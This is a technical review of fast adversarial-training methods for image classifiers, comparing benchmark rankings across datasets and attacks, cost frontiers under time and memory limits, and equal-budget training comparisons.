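The CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet rankings have a correlation of 0.43, so it is hard to say that the order is broadly preserved. Someone who used the CIFAR-10 ranking to choose a method for Tiny-ImageNet could do very badly, because NuAT falls from second place to last. GAT falls from 8th to 18th and FGSM-PCO from 10th to 19th, while ELLE rises from last to 7th. These four methods account for 89% of the total squared rank difference between the two datasets.

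The other 16 methods keep almost the same order. Leaving out the methods that move most is bound to raise the correlation, so the second column describes the pattern but doesn't test it. Even so, a correlation of 0.94 is high. Pan and Yao's statement is roughly true of most methods but badly wrong about a few, and they note that some methods degrade more sharply on harder datasets. The top of the ranking is steadier than the correlations for all 20 methods suggest, with averaged PGD, LIET and FGSM-PGI among the first four on every dataset.

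ELLE's rise is probably due to chance. Its CIFAR-10 average of 32.46% has a standard deviation of 25.27 points over three runs. If two runs scored about the same and the third collapsed, the two must have scored near 47% and the third near 3%. With an average of 47%, ELLE would have ranked around 14th on CIFAR-10 instead of last.

The other three methods all have high scores on CIFAR-10 and low robustness on datasets with more classes. Two of them, GAT and NuAT, penalise differences between outputs, but they seem to fail in different ways. On Tiny-ImageNet, GAT has 57.33% clean accuracy in the benchmark and NuAT only 26.63%, although their robust accuracies are about a percentage point apart. That would fit a penalty that is too weak in GAT and too strong in NuAT. FGSM-PGI and LIET also penalise output differences and stay robust on these datasets, so using such a penalty doesn't in itself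 cause the low robustness.

N-AAER is missing from these correlations because the benchmark's Tiny-ImageNet table omits it. Pan later reported its Tiny-ImageNet average as 8.74%, lower than that of any of the other 20 methods, although its 47.38% on CIFAR-10 was respectable. Including it would slightly lower the correlation between the two datasets, to 0.42.

All three datasets are small by current standards. Jia and colleagues also tested four methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and a perturbation limit of 4/255. PGD scored 34.96%, FGSM-LAW 30.12%, Free-AT 28.58% and FGSM-RS 26.24%. FGSM-LAW trailed PGD by almost five points, although it had led by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on Tiny-ImageNet. The cause is uncertain because the network and the perturbation limit also changed, but the evidence that single-step training can match PGD comes almost entirely from the smaller datasets.

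### How the test attack changes the order

On CIFAR-10, the benchmark's rankings under PGD-50 and AutoAttack have a correlation of 0.91, but averaged PGD ranks eighth under PGD-50 and first under AutoAttack.

LIET shows the difference most clearly. On CIFAR-10, it beats averaged PGD by 1.8 points under PGD-50 (55.97% to 54.17%) but trails by 0.5 points under AutoAttack (49.99% to 50.49%). On CIFAR-100, it leads by 0.5 points under PGD-50 and trails by 0.3 under AutoAttack. On Tiny-ImageNet, it leads under both attacks, though its 0.11-point lead under AutoAttack is too small to be meaningful. Using only PGD scores, a paper could accurately report that a single-step method beat multi-step training on all three datasets.

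Single-step methods generally lose more accuracy than PGD training when the test changes from PGD-50 to AutoAttack. In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 results, the two entries for PGD training lose 2.0 and 3.7 points, while 17 of the other 19 methods lose between 4.4 and 6.4. Pan trained networks with a single-step method under the same protocol and found that AutoAttack's two versions of PGD caught practically every failure. Adding FAB and Square Attack lowered accuracy by at most 0.02 points. This suggests that ordinary PGD misses those failures because of its loss function and fixed step size, not because gradient-based attacks fail on these networks.

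The two exceptions lose far more. Kim and colleagues' method, which the benchmark calls SSAT, has 51.46% accuracy under PGD-50 and 38.33% under AutoAttack. It is 2.6 points ahead of Free-AT under PGD-50 but 6 points behind under AutoAttack. Oddly, Jia and colleagues found a gap of only 2 points for the same method, with 39.15% under PGD-50 and 37.15% under AutoAttack. The two studies' AutoAttack results are within 1.2 points of each other, but their PGD results differ by more than 12. Something in the benchmark's recipe or code seems to have made the method better at resisting PGD without making it much more robust. Label smoothing is one possible cause, since it changes the loss that PGD attacks, but neither study tested this.

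ELLE is the other exception, with a gap of 14.7 points that appears to come from its collapsed run. The benchmark also uses a newer test, CR Attack, which Pan, Yao and colleagues published in 2025. The earlier arithmetic puts the collapsed run's accuracy at about 37% under PGD-50, 25% under CR Attack and 3% under AutoAttack. CR Attack is within 0.2 points of AutoAttack for every other method on CIFAR-10, so it works well on networks that haven't collapsed, but it could greatly overstate the robustness of this one. NuAT on CIFAR-100 has a smaller gap of the same kind, with 17.66% under CR Attack and 14.41% under AutoAttack.

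Robustness trades off against clean accuracy here too. On CIFAR-10, GAT trails NuAT by 1 point under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy is 4.1 points higher (85.10% against 80.98%). Many users would prefer GAT, although six other single-step methods rank above it.

### Can one recipe be fair to every method?

Label smoothing and weight averaging may help some methods more than others, even when every method uses them. Pan and Yao's conclusion that they "do not introduce any comparative advantage" therefore doesn't follow from applying them to every method.

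The choice of shared training recipe seems to affect some methods more than others. FGSM-PGI's AutoAttack accuracy is 0.9 points higher with the benchmark's recipe than with Jia and colleagues' on both CIFAR datasets, while GradAlign's is 5.4 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 8.9 points higher on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, GradAlign is nine points behind FGSM-PGI in Jia and colleagues' study but less than a point behind in the newer benchmark. Readers of the two studies would form quite different opinions of GradAlign, even though each study used the same settings for every method. Differences between the two implementations could account for some of this.

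Learning rates are another example. The benchmark uses a peak of 0.1 for every method. For a shorter schedule, Jia and colleagues used 0.3 for GradAlign and Kim and colleagues' method and 0.2 for the rest, following earlier papers. Teymourian and colleagues lowered the peak to 0.04 for Free-AT alone, on the advice of Wong and colleagues. In Teymourian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results with a PreActResNet-18, Free-AT was 1.7 points behind N-FGSM, compared with 3.4 points in the benchmark. The wider gap in the benchmark is consistent with 0.1 being too high for Free-AT, but the two comparisons also differ in schedule, network and amount of training.

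Benchmarks could instead tune each method, but the results would then depend on how much tuning each one got. Even with a shared protocol, new methods can get more tuning than old ones. Pan added his new method to the benchmark's published table without retraining any of the older methods. On CIFAR-100, it averaged 26.10% with one pair of penalty weights, half a point below LIET. After more tuning, it averaged 27.15%, half a point above LIET. NuAT, which uses the same kind of penalty, stayed in the table at 14.41%.

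Equal epochs also favour methods that do more work in each epoch. The seven best single-step methods in the benchmark on CIFAR-10 all took at least 28% longer to train than plain FGSM. If N-FGSM ran more epochs to match the leaders' training time, it might close part of its two-point gap to them, or it might collapse. An equal-epoch comparison can't show which would happen.

Reimplementing every method in a common codebase removes accidental differences between programs, but a mistake in one method's code then looks like a weakness of the method. For example, Pan and Yao describe NuAT as enforcing consistency "under noise augmentation", although its distinctive feature is its nuclear-norm penalty. This may only be loose wording, and the benchmark's NuAT results closely match those of Jia and colleagues, which suggests that the code is sound. GAT is harder to judge because its clean accuracy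 on Tiny-ImageNet is 41.84% in Jia and colleagues' results and 57.33% in the benchmark, while its robust accuracy differs by less than two points. The two teams may well have trained it with different penalty weights.

The benchmark also covers a narrow range of datasets. Teymourian and colleagues argue that when everyone in a field tests on the same few datasets, repeated tuning gradually fits the methods to those test sets, even if every team uses a proper validation split. N-FGSM's collapse on PathMNIST supports their concern.

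### The authors' own methods, and the case for released code

Both teams tested their own methods, and both did well. In Jia and colleagues' study, FGSM-LAW comes first on all three datasets. Members of the team also developed FGSM-PGI and FGSM-SDI, and on CIFAR-100 these three are the top fast methods. Pan and Yao tested LIET and three versions of FGSM-UAP, which start the attack from universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many images. LIET has the highest AutoAttack score of any single-step method in their benchmark on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and the second highest on CIFAR-10.

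The best safeguard against a benchmark favoring its authors' own method is a test by a rival team. FGSM-PGI did well in such a test, beating all three versions of FGSM-UAP on every dataset in Pan and Yao's own benchmark. LIET and FGSM-LAW have no comparable result. Jia and colleagues published before LIET existed, Pan and Yao left out FGSM-LAW, and Teymourian and colleagues tested neither. A claim that LIET is better than FGSM-PGI therefore depends on one team's runs and a CIFAR-10 gap of 0.1 points, or about ten test images.

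Pan and Yao respond to doubts of this kind by letting anyone check the benchmark. They have released its source code, configuration files and results, and their project page describes the order in which every run loads its settings, trains and tests. Mehouachi and Jabari have used the code to test $l^p$-FGSM, and Pan has used the published training curves to study collapsed runs. Readers should be able to answer several open questions from the configuration files alone, including those about the number of PGD steps, Free-AT's replays and the weight of NuAT's penalty.

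Checking the scores requires training the networks again. The benchmark's published training times for its 21 methods on CIFAR-10 add up to about 17 hours, so three runs of each would take 52 hours on a similar graphics card, plus the time to run AutoAttack. Checking a single score takes much less time. For example, three runs of N-FGSM take just over an hour and a half.

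## Which methods win under a time or memory limit

An equal-epoch benchmark ranks methods by robustness alone, although the slowest method in Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results took almost four times as long to train as the fastest. Pan and Yao also published every method's training time and peak memory, so readers can make a more practical comparison by finding which method gives the most robust network within a given time or memory limit.

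### The cost frontier on CIFAR-10

A method is on the cost frontier, or Pareto frontier, if no other method beats it on robustness and cost together. If method $i$ has accuracy $a_i$ under AutoAttack and training time $t_i$, then method $j$ rules it out when

$$a_j \ge a_i \quad \text{and} \quad t_j \le t_i,$$

and at least one of the two is a real difference rather than a tie. The frontier consists of the methods that nothing rules out.

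The easiest way to find the best method for any time limit is to sort the methods by training time and keep each one only if it is more robust than every faster method. On CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS-CS is the fastest, at 1,824 seconds, and reaches 48.64% robust accuracy. The next eight methods take between 1,864 and 2,142 seconds, but none gets above 47.77%. FGSM-UAP (2,552 seconds, 49.44%) and LIET (2,605 seconds, 49.99%) each set a new best. The next four methods, including FGSM-PGI, are less robust than LIET, and then NuAT reaches 50.10%. Another four fail to beat NuAT, and the list ends with averaged PGD, at 50.49%.

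| Method | Training time | AutoAttack | Best choice for limits between |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS-CS | 1,824 s | 48.64% | 1,824 and 2,552 s |
| FGSM-UAP | 2,552 s | 49.44% | 2,552 and 2,605 s |
| LIET | 2,605 s | 49.99% | 2,605 and 2,937 s |
| NuAT | 2,937 s | 50.10% | 2,937 and 7,027 s |
| Averaged PGD | 7,027 s | 50.49% | 7,027 s and above |

FGSM-RS-CS wins with a limit of 2,000 seconds, LIET with 2,700, NuAT with 3,000 and averaged PGD with no limit. The limits in seconds apply only to Pan and Yao's machine, but they are about 1.0, 1.35 and 1.5 times the training time of plain FGSM.

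Some of these wins depend on small differences in training time. With a limit of 2,600 seconds, LIET runs over by five seconds, so FGSM-UAP wins with half a point less robustness. Repeated timings of the same method could easily differ by more than five seconds.

The frontier also depends on the test attack. Under PGD-50, FGSM-UAP scores 55.77% and averaged PGD only 54.17%, so averaged PGD drops off the frontier. The $l^p$-FGSM variant with a noisy start and an output penalty, which Mehouachi and Jabari trained under the same protocol, would join the frontier because its PGD-50 score of 56.12% is the highest. Its relative training time of 1.42 corresponds to about 2,830 seconds on Pan and Yao's machine. Under AutoAttack, the same variant scores 49.62% and is off the frontier because LIET is both faster and more robust.

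### CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet

On CIFAR-100, four methods are on the frontier of training time and accuracy: N-AAER (1,731 seconds, 22.74%), FGSM-RS-CS (1,878 seconds, 26.20%), LIET (2,344 seconds, 26.64%) and averaged PGD (7,015 seconds, 26.90%). NuAT, which wins on CIFAR-10 under a 3,000-second limit, has the lowest accuracy of all 21 methods on CIFAR-100.

On Tiny-ImageNet, six methods score higher than every faster method: plain FGSM (8,109 seconds, 14.87%), FGSM-RS (8,129 seconds, 16.33%), N-FGSM (8,163 seconds, 18.79%), FGSM-UAP (10,994 seconds, 18.90%), FGSM-PGI (11,200 seconds, 19.55%) and LIET (11,463 seconds, 19.88%). Averaged PGD is not among them because LIET scores slightly higher in well under half the time.

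Not all the methods on these frontiers are sensible choices. A frontier always includes the fastest method, however weak, and the most robust one, however slow. Plain FGSM is on the Tiny-ImageNet frontier because it finished 54 seconds before N-FGSM in a run of more than two hours, and it is almost four points less robust. N-AAER's place on the CIFAR-100 frontier is just as doubtful. It was 147 seconds faster than FGSM-RS-CS, but its measured time is suspiciously short for a method that adds work to N-FGSM.

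LIET saves 4.8 hours per run over averaged PGD on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 1.2 hours on CIFAR-10, and loses no robustness on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan and Yao write that the efficiency advantage over averaged PGD narrows on Tiny-ImageNet, which is true for LIET if the advantage is measured as a ratio. Averaged PGD takes 2.5 times as long as LIET there, compared with 2.7 times on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 times on CIFAR-100.

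### Adding memory

Memory hardly affects the choice on the CIFAR datasets, where no method needs more than 3.66 GB. On Tiny-ImageNet, peak memory ranges from 4.47 to 21.21 GB, so a frontier based only on training time and robustness can be misleading. FGSM-PGI is on that frontier only because it trained 2.3% faster than LIET, a difference that a second timing could reverse. It uses 18.57 GB, compared with 4.61 GB for LIET, and is 0.33 points less robust.

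FGSM-PGI and the related FGSM-MEP-CS (21.21 GB) don't fit in 8 GB, and neither do ELLE (8.85 GB) or FGSM-PCO (13.84 GB). The other five methods on the time frontier all fit. ELLE and FGSM-PCO fit on a 16 GB card, but both are slower and less robust than LIET, so the frontier is the same as at 8 GB.

Teymourian and colleagues could not train ATAS, an adaptive step-size method, on Tiny-ImageNet because it needed more than the 24 GB of memory on their RTX 4090. Smaller batches would not have helped, because ATAS's memory use grows with the size of the dataset. Smaller batches would probably solve a memory shortage for ELLE, whose extra memory grows with the batch, but changing the batch size for one method breaks the shared training recipe. Methods that store perturbations face the graphics card's memory limit only if their code keeps the perturbations on the card.

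The other option is to treat memory as a third criterion, so that one method rules out another only if it is at least as good on robustness, time and memory. Averaged PGD then returns to the Tiny-ImageNet frontier because it uses 4.56 GB and LIET uses 4.61 GB. That saving is too small to justify choosing averaged PGD, which takes 2.5 times as long as LIET and is 0.11 points less robust. FGSM-CUAP, a variant of FGSM-UAP, also joins the frontier, with only 0.01 GB less memory than LIET. Unaveraged PGD training joins because it uses the least memory, 4.47 GB, though its robustness is only 17.04%.

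The frontier therefore grows from six of the 20 methods to nine. Using clean accuracy as the third criterion on CIFAR-10 also enlarges the frontier, to ten of the 21 methods. These include GAT, which is a sensible choice, but also Kim and colleagues' method, which has 84.80% clean accuracy and only 38.33% under AutoAttack. Each added criterion makes it harder to rule a method out, and with enough criteria the frontier no longer narrows the choice.

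### Frontiers with tolerances

Under the usual definition of a Pareto frontier, a difference of 0.01 GB or five seconds counts as a real advantage. A more useful frontier needs to ignore differences below set tolerances, and anyone who publishes one should state those tolerances.

Reasonable values for these tables are 0.3 points under AutoAttack and 10% of training time. The leading methods on CIFAR-10 have standard deviations of up to about 0.2 points over three runs. If both methods have a standard deviation of 0.16, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

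$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16^2 + 0.16^2}{3}} \approx 0.13,$$

so 0.3 points is a little more than two standard errors. The 10% for time matches the largest differences between the benchmark's timings of the same method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

One method rules out another if it is better by more than the tolerance on one criterion and is not worse by more than the tolerance on the other.

| Dataset | Exact frontier | Frontier with tolerances |
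|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM-RS-CS, FGSM-UAP, LIET, NuAT, averaged PGD | FGSM-RS-CS, LIET, FGSM-PGI, averaged PGD |
| CIFAR-100 | N-AAER, FGSM-RS-CS, LIET, averaged PGD | FGSM-RS-CS, LIET |
| Tiny-ImageNet | FGSM, FGSM-RS, N-FGSM, FGSM-UAP, FGSM-PGI, LIET | N-FGSM, LIET |

Most of the doubtful entries drop off the frontier. NuAT goes on CIFAR-10 because it takes 13% longer than LIET for a gain of 0.11 points, and averaged PGD goes on CIFAR-100 because it takes three times as long as LIET for a gain of 0.26. FGSM-PGI joins the CIFAR-10 frontier because it is only 0.10 points and 41 seconds behind LIET, which is too close to tell the two apart reliably from the tables. On Tiny-ImageNet, only N-FGSM and LIET remain, even with memory added as a third criterion with a tolerance of 0.1 GB.

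A small change in the tolerance can change which methods are on the frontier. FGSM-PGI is not on the Tiny-ImageNet frontier because LIET leads it by 0.33 points, just over the tolerance, so a slightly larger tolerance would include FGSM-PGI. Small gaps can also add up. With a tolerance of 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, NuAT would rule out averaged PGD, which is 0.39 points ahead of it, and LIET would rule out NuAT. The frontier would then have no method within 0.4 points of the best score, even though each elimination was within the tolerance. The most robust method is therefore worth checking separately before discarding it.

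New methods can change a frontier quickly. Pan reports that his single-step method with weight resets takes 1.05 hours (3,780 seconds) per run. The times he gives for other methods match the benchmark's CIFAR results, so the figures seem comparable. On CIFAR-10 his method scores 50.45%, 0.04 points below averaged PGD, and takes little more than half the time. With the tolerances above, it replaces averaged PGD on the frontier. On CIFAR-100 it scores 27.15% and removes averaged PGD from the frontier even without tolerances. No other method scores as high as its 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, so it would join that frontier too, whatever its training time.

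Pan gives no memory figures, but the method probably needs about as much memory as NuAT, because both penalise differences between clean and perturbed outputs.

### Other ways to combine robustness and cost

A frontier usually leaves several methods to choose from. Setting a fixed time or memory limit narrows the choice to one, and is the best approach for a user who really has such a limit, such as a card with 8 GB or a machine that is free overnight. Its weakness is that it excludes even methods that are just over the limit, as with LIET at 2,600 seconds.

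Someone without a firm limit could ask how much robustness each extra hour of training buys. On the CIFAR-10 frontier, the steps from one method to the next are:

| Step | Points gained | Extra time | Points per extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS-CS to FGSM-UAP | 0.80 | 728 s | 4.0 |
| FGSM-UAP to LIET | 0.55 | 53 s | 37 |
| LIET to NuAT | 0.11 | 332 s | 1.2 |
| NuAT to averaged PGD | 0.39 | 4,090 s | 0.34 |

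The gain per extra hour is informative when training times differ widely. Moving from FGSM-RS-CS straight to LIET gains 6.2 points per extra hour, while moving from LIET to averaged PGD gains 0.41. The figure of 37 is meaningless because it comes from dividing by a time difference smaller than the noise. If LIET had run 3% faster, the extra time would have been negative.

A combined score turns this into a single number by putting a price on time:

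$$S = a - \lambda t$$

In the score $a - \lambda t$, $a$ is accuracy under AutoAttack, $t$ is training time in hours, and $\lambda$ is the number of accuracy points the user would give up to save an hour. The ranking of LIET and averaged PGD depends on $\lambda$. At 0.3 points per hour, averaged PGD scores 49.90 and LIET scores 49.77. At 0.5, LIET scores 49.63 and averaged PGD scores 49.51. The ranking reverses at 0.41, and users have to choose $\lambda$ themselves because the benchmark doesn't determine it. Someone who trains one network and uses it for years may accept an extra hour of training for 0.4 points, while someone who trains hundreds of networks probably won't.

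FGSM-UAP does not win at any value of $\lambda$. It beats FGSM-RS-CS only when $\lambda$ is below 4.0 points per hour, and at all those values LIET beats both. Some methods that would win under a fixed limit can therefore never win under a linear score.

Many combined scores first rescale each criterion from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best, so the ranking can also depend on which methods are included. Suppose that robustness gets 80% of the weight and speed 20%. If the scale covers all 21 methods, LIET scores 0.95 and averaged PGD 0.80. If it covers only the five methods on the frontier, LIET falls to 0.75 and averaged PGD wins with the same 0.80. Removing the weak methods makes the range of robustness much narrower, so a half-point difference in robustness changes the score more.

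Teymourian and colleagues rescale accuracy differently, dividing each score by the best score for the same dataset and network. This makes it easier to see whether a method does well across datasets and networks, but it also makes a percentage point count for more when the best score is lower. One point is 2% of a best score of 50% and 5% of a best score of 20%. They plot time and memory separately, so they don't have to decide how much weight to give each.

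Pan and Yao use radar charts, which give each criterion its own axis and draw each method as a polygon. Five of their eight axes measure robustness under different attacks, and the other three measure clean accuracy, time and memory, so a large polygon mostly reflects robustness.

The charts include only the top two methods on each axis, which can hide better options. Pan and Yao use them to recommend ZeroGrad, which sets the smallest gradient values to zero, as a well-rounded method on Tiny-ImageNet. But N-FGSM is better than ZeroGrad on seven of the eight criteria in their table and equal on memory, so a frontier would have excluded ZeroGrad. ZeroGrad could count as a top-two method only on memory, where five methods, including N-FGSM, tie for second place at 4.56 GB. Some of the differences are within the noise, but the table gives no reason to prefer ZeroGrad.

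### Methods and training lengths missing from the frontier

A frontier can include only methods that someone has run. Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 table has no competitive method between NuAT at 2,937 seconds and averaged PGD at 7,027, partly because it doesn't include PGD training with two or three steps. Teymourian and colleagues tested two-step PGD, which takes three passes per batch, one more than SORA and N-FGSM. On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, it would not have made the frontier, because it scored 42.30% under AutoAttack while N-FGSM scored 43.95% with fewer passes. On PathMNIST with the same network, SORA scored 35.54%, two-step PGD 40.84% and ten-step PGD 50.70%. The extra pass added more than five points over SORA, so a multi-step method is the better choice there for a user who has time for three passes per batch.

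The most important limitation is that every training time in the benchmark comes from a 100-epoch run, so the tables can't show how a faster method would perform if it trained for as long as a slower one. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM could have trained for 134 epochs in the time LIET took, and for 362 epochs in the time averaged PGD took.

The same problem affects slow methods under a short limit. Averaged PGD loses at 2,000 seconds only because its 100 epochs don't fit. About 28 epochs would fit, but the benchmark has no run of that length with a learning-rate schedule planned for it. If the shorter schedule lowered its score by two points, for example, averaged PGD would score about 48.5%, almost the same as the winner at that limit, FGSM-RS-CS, with 48.64%. A smaller drop would put averaged PGD ahead, so the benchmark doesn't show which method is best for a 2,000-second run.

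## Experiments that match training time directly

Researchers can find the best method for a given training time by giving every method that time and comparing accuracy, or by setting a target accuracy and comparing how long each method takes to reach it. Few have done either for fast adversarial training. The best data are still from 2020, when Wong and colleagues introduced FGSM-RS.

### How much of the 2020 speed-up came from the method

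In their abstract, Wong and colleagues report training a robust CIFAR-10 classifier in 6 minutes, compared with 10 hours for Free-AT. Most of that difference comes from two techniques they borrowed from DAWNBench, a competition for training ordinary networks quickly, rather than from the attack. The techniques are a learning rate that rises and then falls, and mixed-precision arithmetic. Wong and colleagues then retrained the older methods with the same techniques.

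| Method | Recipe | Epochs | Training time | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | Original | 205 | 4,966 min | 45.80% |
| PGD-7 | Faster | 40 | 68.8 min | 50.69% |
| Free-AT | Original | 205 | 785 min | 46.33% |
| Free-AT | Faster | 96 | 20.91 min | 46.18% |
| FGSM-RS | Faster | 30 | 12.17 min | 46.06% |

The faster recipe cut PGD-7's training time by a factor of 72. Replacing PGD-7 with FGSM-RS cut it by a further factor of 5.7. Together, the two changes made training about 408 times faster, but only the factor of 5.7 comes from the single-step method.

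The factor of 72 also includes a change of network. PGD-7 went from 205 epochs to 40, a 5.1-fold speedup, and each epoch became 14 times shorter. The shorter epochs come from the new network, more efficient code and lower precision, though precision probably contributed little, judging by the modest savings on ImageNet.

Free-AT's epochs became 15 times shorter, almost the same gain as for PGD-7, but Free-AT still needed 96 epochs. The 785 minutes is a published figure from other hardware. When Wong and colleagues ran the original Free-AT code on their own card, it took 674 minutes, so the faster recipe made training 32 times faster instead of 38.

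Even the factor of 5.7 partly reflects a difference in the number of epochs. An epoch of PGD-7 took 4.2 times as long as an epoch of FGSM-RS, and PGD-7 ran for 40 epochs instead of 30. With the extra time, PGD-7 gained 4.6 points of robust accuracy. Measuring how much faster FGSM-RS is requires comparing the two methods at the same accuracy.

### Time to 45% robust accuracy

Wong and colleagues did this with their target of 45% robust accuracy, averaging three runs at each training length.

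| Method | Epochs needed | Seconds per epoch | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 10 | 104.94 | 17.49 min |
| Free-AT | 80 | 13.08 | 17.44 min |
| FGSM-RS | 15 | 25.36 | 6.34 min |

At this target, FGSM-RS is 2.8 times faster than either of the others. This speedup is the paper's best estimate of how much time the single-step method itself saves, and it is far smaller than the gap between 6 minutes and 10 hours.

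The result depends heavily on the target. Wong and colleagues chose 45% because earlier work had reached about that level. That target suits FGSM-RS, which gained only about one more point when its training time doubled. PGD-7 reached 50.69% in 68.8 minutes, while no single-step variant in the same table exceeded 46.06%. FGSM-RS might never have reached a 50% target. A time-to-target comparison therefore needs several targets, including one that only the best methods can reach.

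The same data allow a rough comparison at equal training time. FGSM-RS reached 46.06% in 12.17 minutes. PGD-7 could have run for about 7 epochs in that time, but it needed 10 to reach 45%, so FGSM-RS does better at that budget. In 68.8 minutes, FGSM-RS could have run for more than 160 epochs, but all 25 of Li and colleagues' long FGSM-RS runs collapsed before epoch 70. PGD-7 almost certainly does better at the longer budget, so the order changes somewhere between 12 and 69 minutes.

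An appendix to the paper reports one comparison at equal computation, on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255. FGSM-RS ran for 15 epochs of two passes each, so Wong and colleagues gave Free-AT 30 epochs of one pass each, with the same speed-up techniques. Free-AT reached at most 27.81%, against 30.18% for FGSM-RS. Free-AT had reached 31.08%, slightly ahead of FGSM-RS, with its original recipe and 92 epochs, which is about three times as many passes.

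Wong and colleagues warn that they did not tune the faster recipe for Free-AT, so its results from the short run may understate how well it can perform. The clean accuracies reported for Free-AT after 15 and 30 epochs are identical to two decimal places. This looks like a copying error, so the clean accuracies in that table are unreliable.

### Fitting the learning rate to the budget

These comparisons work only because Wong and colleagues planned a new schedule for every run length. If $T$ is the total training time and $t$ the time so far, their learning rate for CIFAR-10 is

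$$\eta(t) = \begin{cases} 2\,\eta_{\max}\, t/T & \text{if } t \le T/2 \\ 2\,\eta_{\max}\,(1 - t/T) & \text{if } t > T/2 \end{cases}$$

It rises to its peak $\eta_{\max}$ halfway through and returns to zero at the end, whatever the length of the run.

Suppose someone instead stopped the 40-epoch PGD-7 run after 12.17 minutes to match FGSM-RS. The run would be 18% complete. Its learning rate would be about 0.07 and still rising towards the peak of 0.2, so the weights would still be changing quickly. A run planned for 12.17 minutes would have reached its peak learning rate after about six minutes and spent the rest lowering it, which lets the weights settle. Both networks would have trained for the same time, but only the second would show how well PGD-7 can perform in 12.17 minutes.

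Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, describe how a comparison can produce a false speed-up. Researchers train a baseline and a cheaper method for the same number of steps, and both reach similar accuracy. They call the cheaper method faster because it finishes first. But the baseline might have reached the same accuracy in that time on a shorter schedule, which nobody tried. Kaddour and colleagues found this problem in several of the papers they re-examined. Their rule is to train every method to the end of a fixed budget and to decay the learning rate in the same unit that measures the budget.

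The peak learning rate also needs to be tuned for each method. Wong and colleagues raised it as far as they could without making the training loss diverge, which gave 0.2 for FGSM-RS and PGD-7 but 0.04 for Free-AT. The shape of the schedule can also affect methods differently, so a schedule chosen by one method's inventors is not neutral. While debugging their ImageNet code, de Jorge and colleagues accidentally dropped the learning rate from 0.4 to 0.04 right after the first epoch, instead of lowering it gradually over five. N-FGSM improved in both clean and robust accuracy, while FGSM and FGSM-RS did not.

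### Cheap multi-step training

Most papers compare single-step training with PGD-7 or PGD-10, which makes single-step training look very fast. PGD-2 is harder to beat because it needs only three passes per batch.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained PGD-2 alongside their own method, GradAlign, on CIFAR-10. They trained each method for 30 epochs, except Free-AT, which they trained for 96 single-pass epochs. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, accuracy under PGD-50 with 10 restarts was 45.10% for FGSM-RS, 45.90% for Free-AT, 47.58% for GradAlign, 48.43% for PGD-2 and 50.04% for PGD-10. PGD-2 thus beat GradAlign by 0.85 points with about half the training time. That gap is small, especially since they tested robustness on only 1,000 images, but GradAlign would need a clear lead to justify its longer training time.

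At 16/255, however, PGD-2 collapsed in some of the five runs and averaged 9.92%, with a standard deviation of 14 points, while GradAlign averaged 28.88%. Results on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, follow the same pattern. PGD-2 led GradAlign by 5.2 points at 8/255 and trailed it by 9.7 at 12/255.

De Jorge and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison for N-FGSM, with 30 epochs per method and three runs each. The table shows accuracy under PGD-50 with 10 restarts, and its last row gives the total passes per training image.

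| Perturbation limit | N-FGSM | PGD-2 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 67.09% | 67.62% | 68.29% |
| 6/255 | 56.62% | 57.39% | 58.85% |
| 8/255 | 48.12% | 49.58% | 51.33% |
| 10/255 | 41.56% | 43.30% | 45.02% |
| 12/255 | 36.43% | 38.13% | 39.93% |
| 14/255 | 32.11% | 22.89% | 36.02% |
| 16/255 | 27.67% | 9.60% | 32.22% |
| Passes per image | 60 | 90 | 330 |

Up to 12/255, PGD-2 closes roughly half of the gap between N-FGSM and PGD-10, using one more pass per batch than N-FGSM. Above 12/255, PGD-2 becomes unreliable, with standard deviations of 13 to 15 points. De Jorge and colleagues describe PGD-10 as needing ten times as much computation as N-FGSM, but they count only the attack. With the weight update included, the ratio is 5.5.

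These results don't show which method is better at equal training time, because PGD-2 used 50% more passes than N-FGSM. Training PGD-2 for 20 epochs would match N-FGSM's 60 passes. PGD-2 would still lead at 8/255 if the shorter run lowered its accuracy by less than 1.5 points, which is uncertain.

N-FGSM can also trade clean accuracy for robustness without extra computation. With a step of 10/255 instead of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 49.77%, slightly higher than PGD-2's, but its clean accuracy fell from 80.58% to 76.49%, compared with 81.41% for PGD-2. Adding GAT's output penalty raised N-FGSM's robust accuracy to 51.80%, higher than even PGD-10's, using roughly four passes per batch. That result still needs checking with AutoAttack.

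PGD-2 also needs proper settings to be a fair baseline. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 48.43% by starting from the clean image with a step of half the limit. Adding a random start with the same step size lowered this to 45.06%, and then doubling the step raised it to 48.07%. The weakest version would have lost to GradAlign by 2.5 points. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also mention an earlier paper whose three-step baseline scored only 32.51%, even under a weaker attack, and suggest a poor step size as one explanation. A comparison with PGD-2 is hard to interpret if it doesn't report the step size.

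### Measured times with a swept attack length

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020) came closer to comparing methods by training time in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*. They tried several settings of each method and plotted accuracy under AutoAttack against training time for all runs under 35 minutes.

Their own method, FW-Adapt, changes the number of attack steps during training. It uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which builds a perturbation as a weighted average of full-size FGSM steps taken at successive points. When the gradient signs agree from step to step, the average is near the limit for almost every pixel value, and further steps would add little. When the signs disagree, the steps partly cancel and the perturbation is shorter. At the start of each epoch, FW-Adapt measures this length on a few batches with a two-step attack. If the perturbations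 are longer than a chosen threshold, it halves the number of steps for the rest of the epoch; otherwise it adds two. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255.

| Method | Training time | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 11.1 min | 35.97% |
| FW-Adapt, lower threshold | 11.5 min | 41.80% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 13.9 min | 39.65% |
| PGD-2 | 15.3 min | 44.12% |
| FW-Adapt, higher threshold | 16.9 min | 45.09% |
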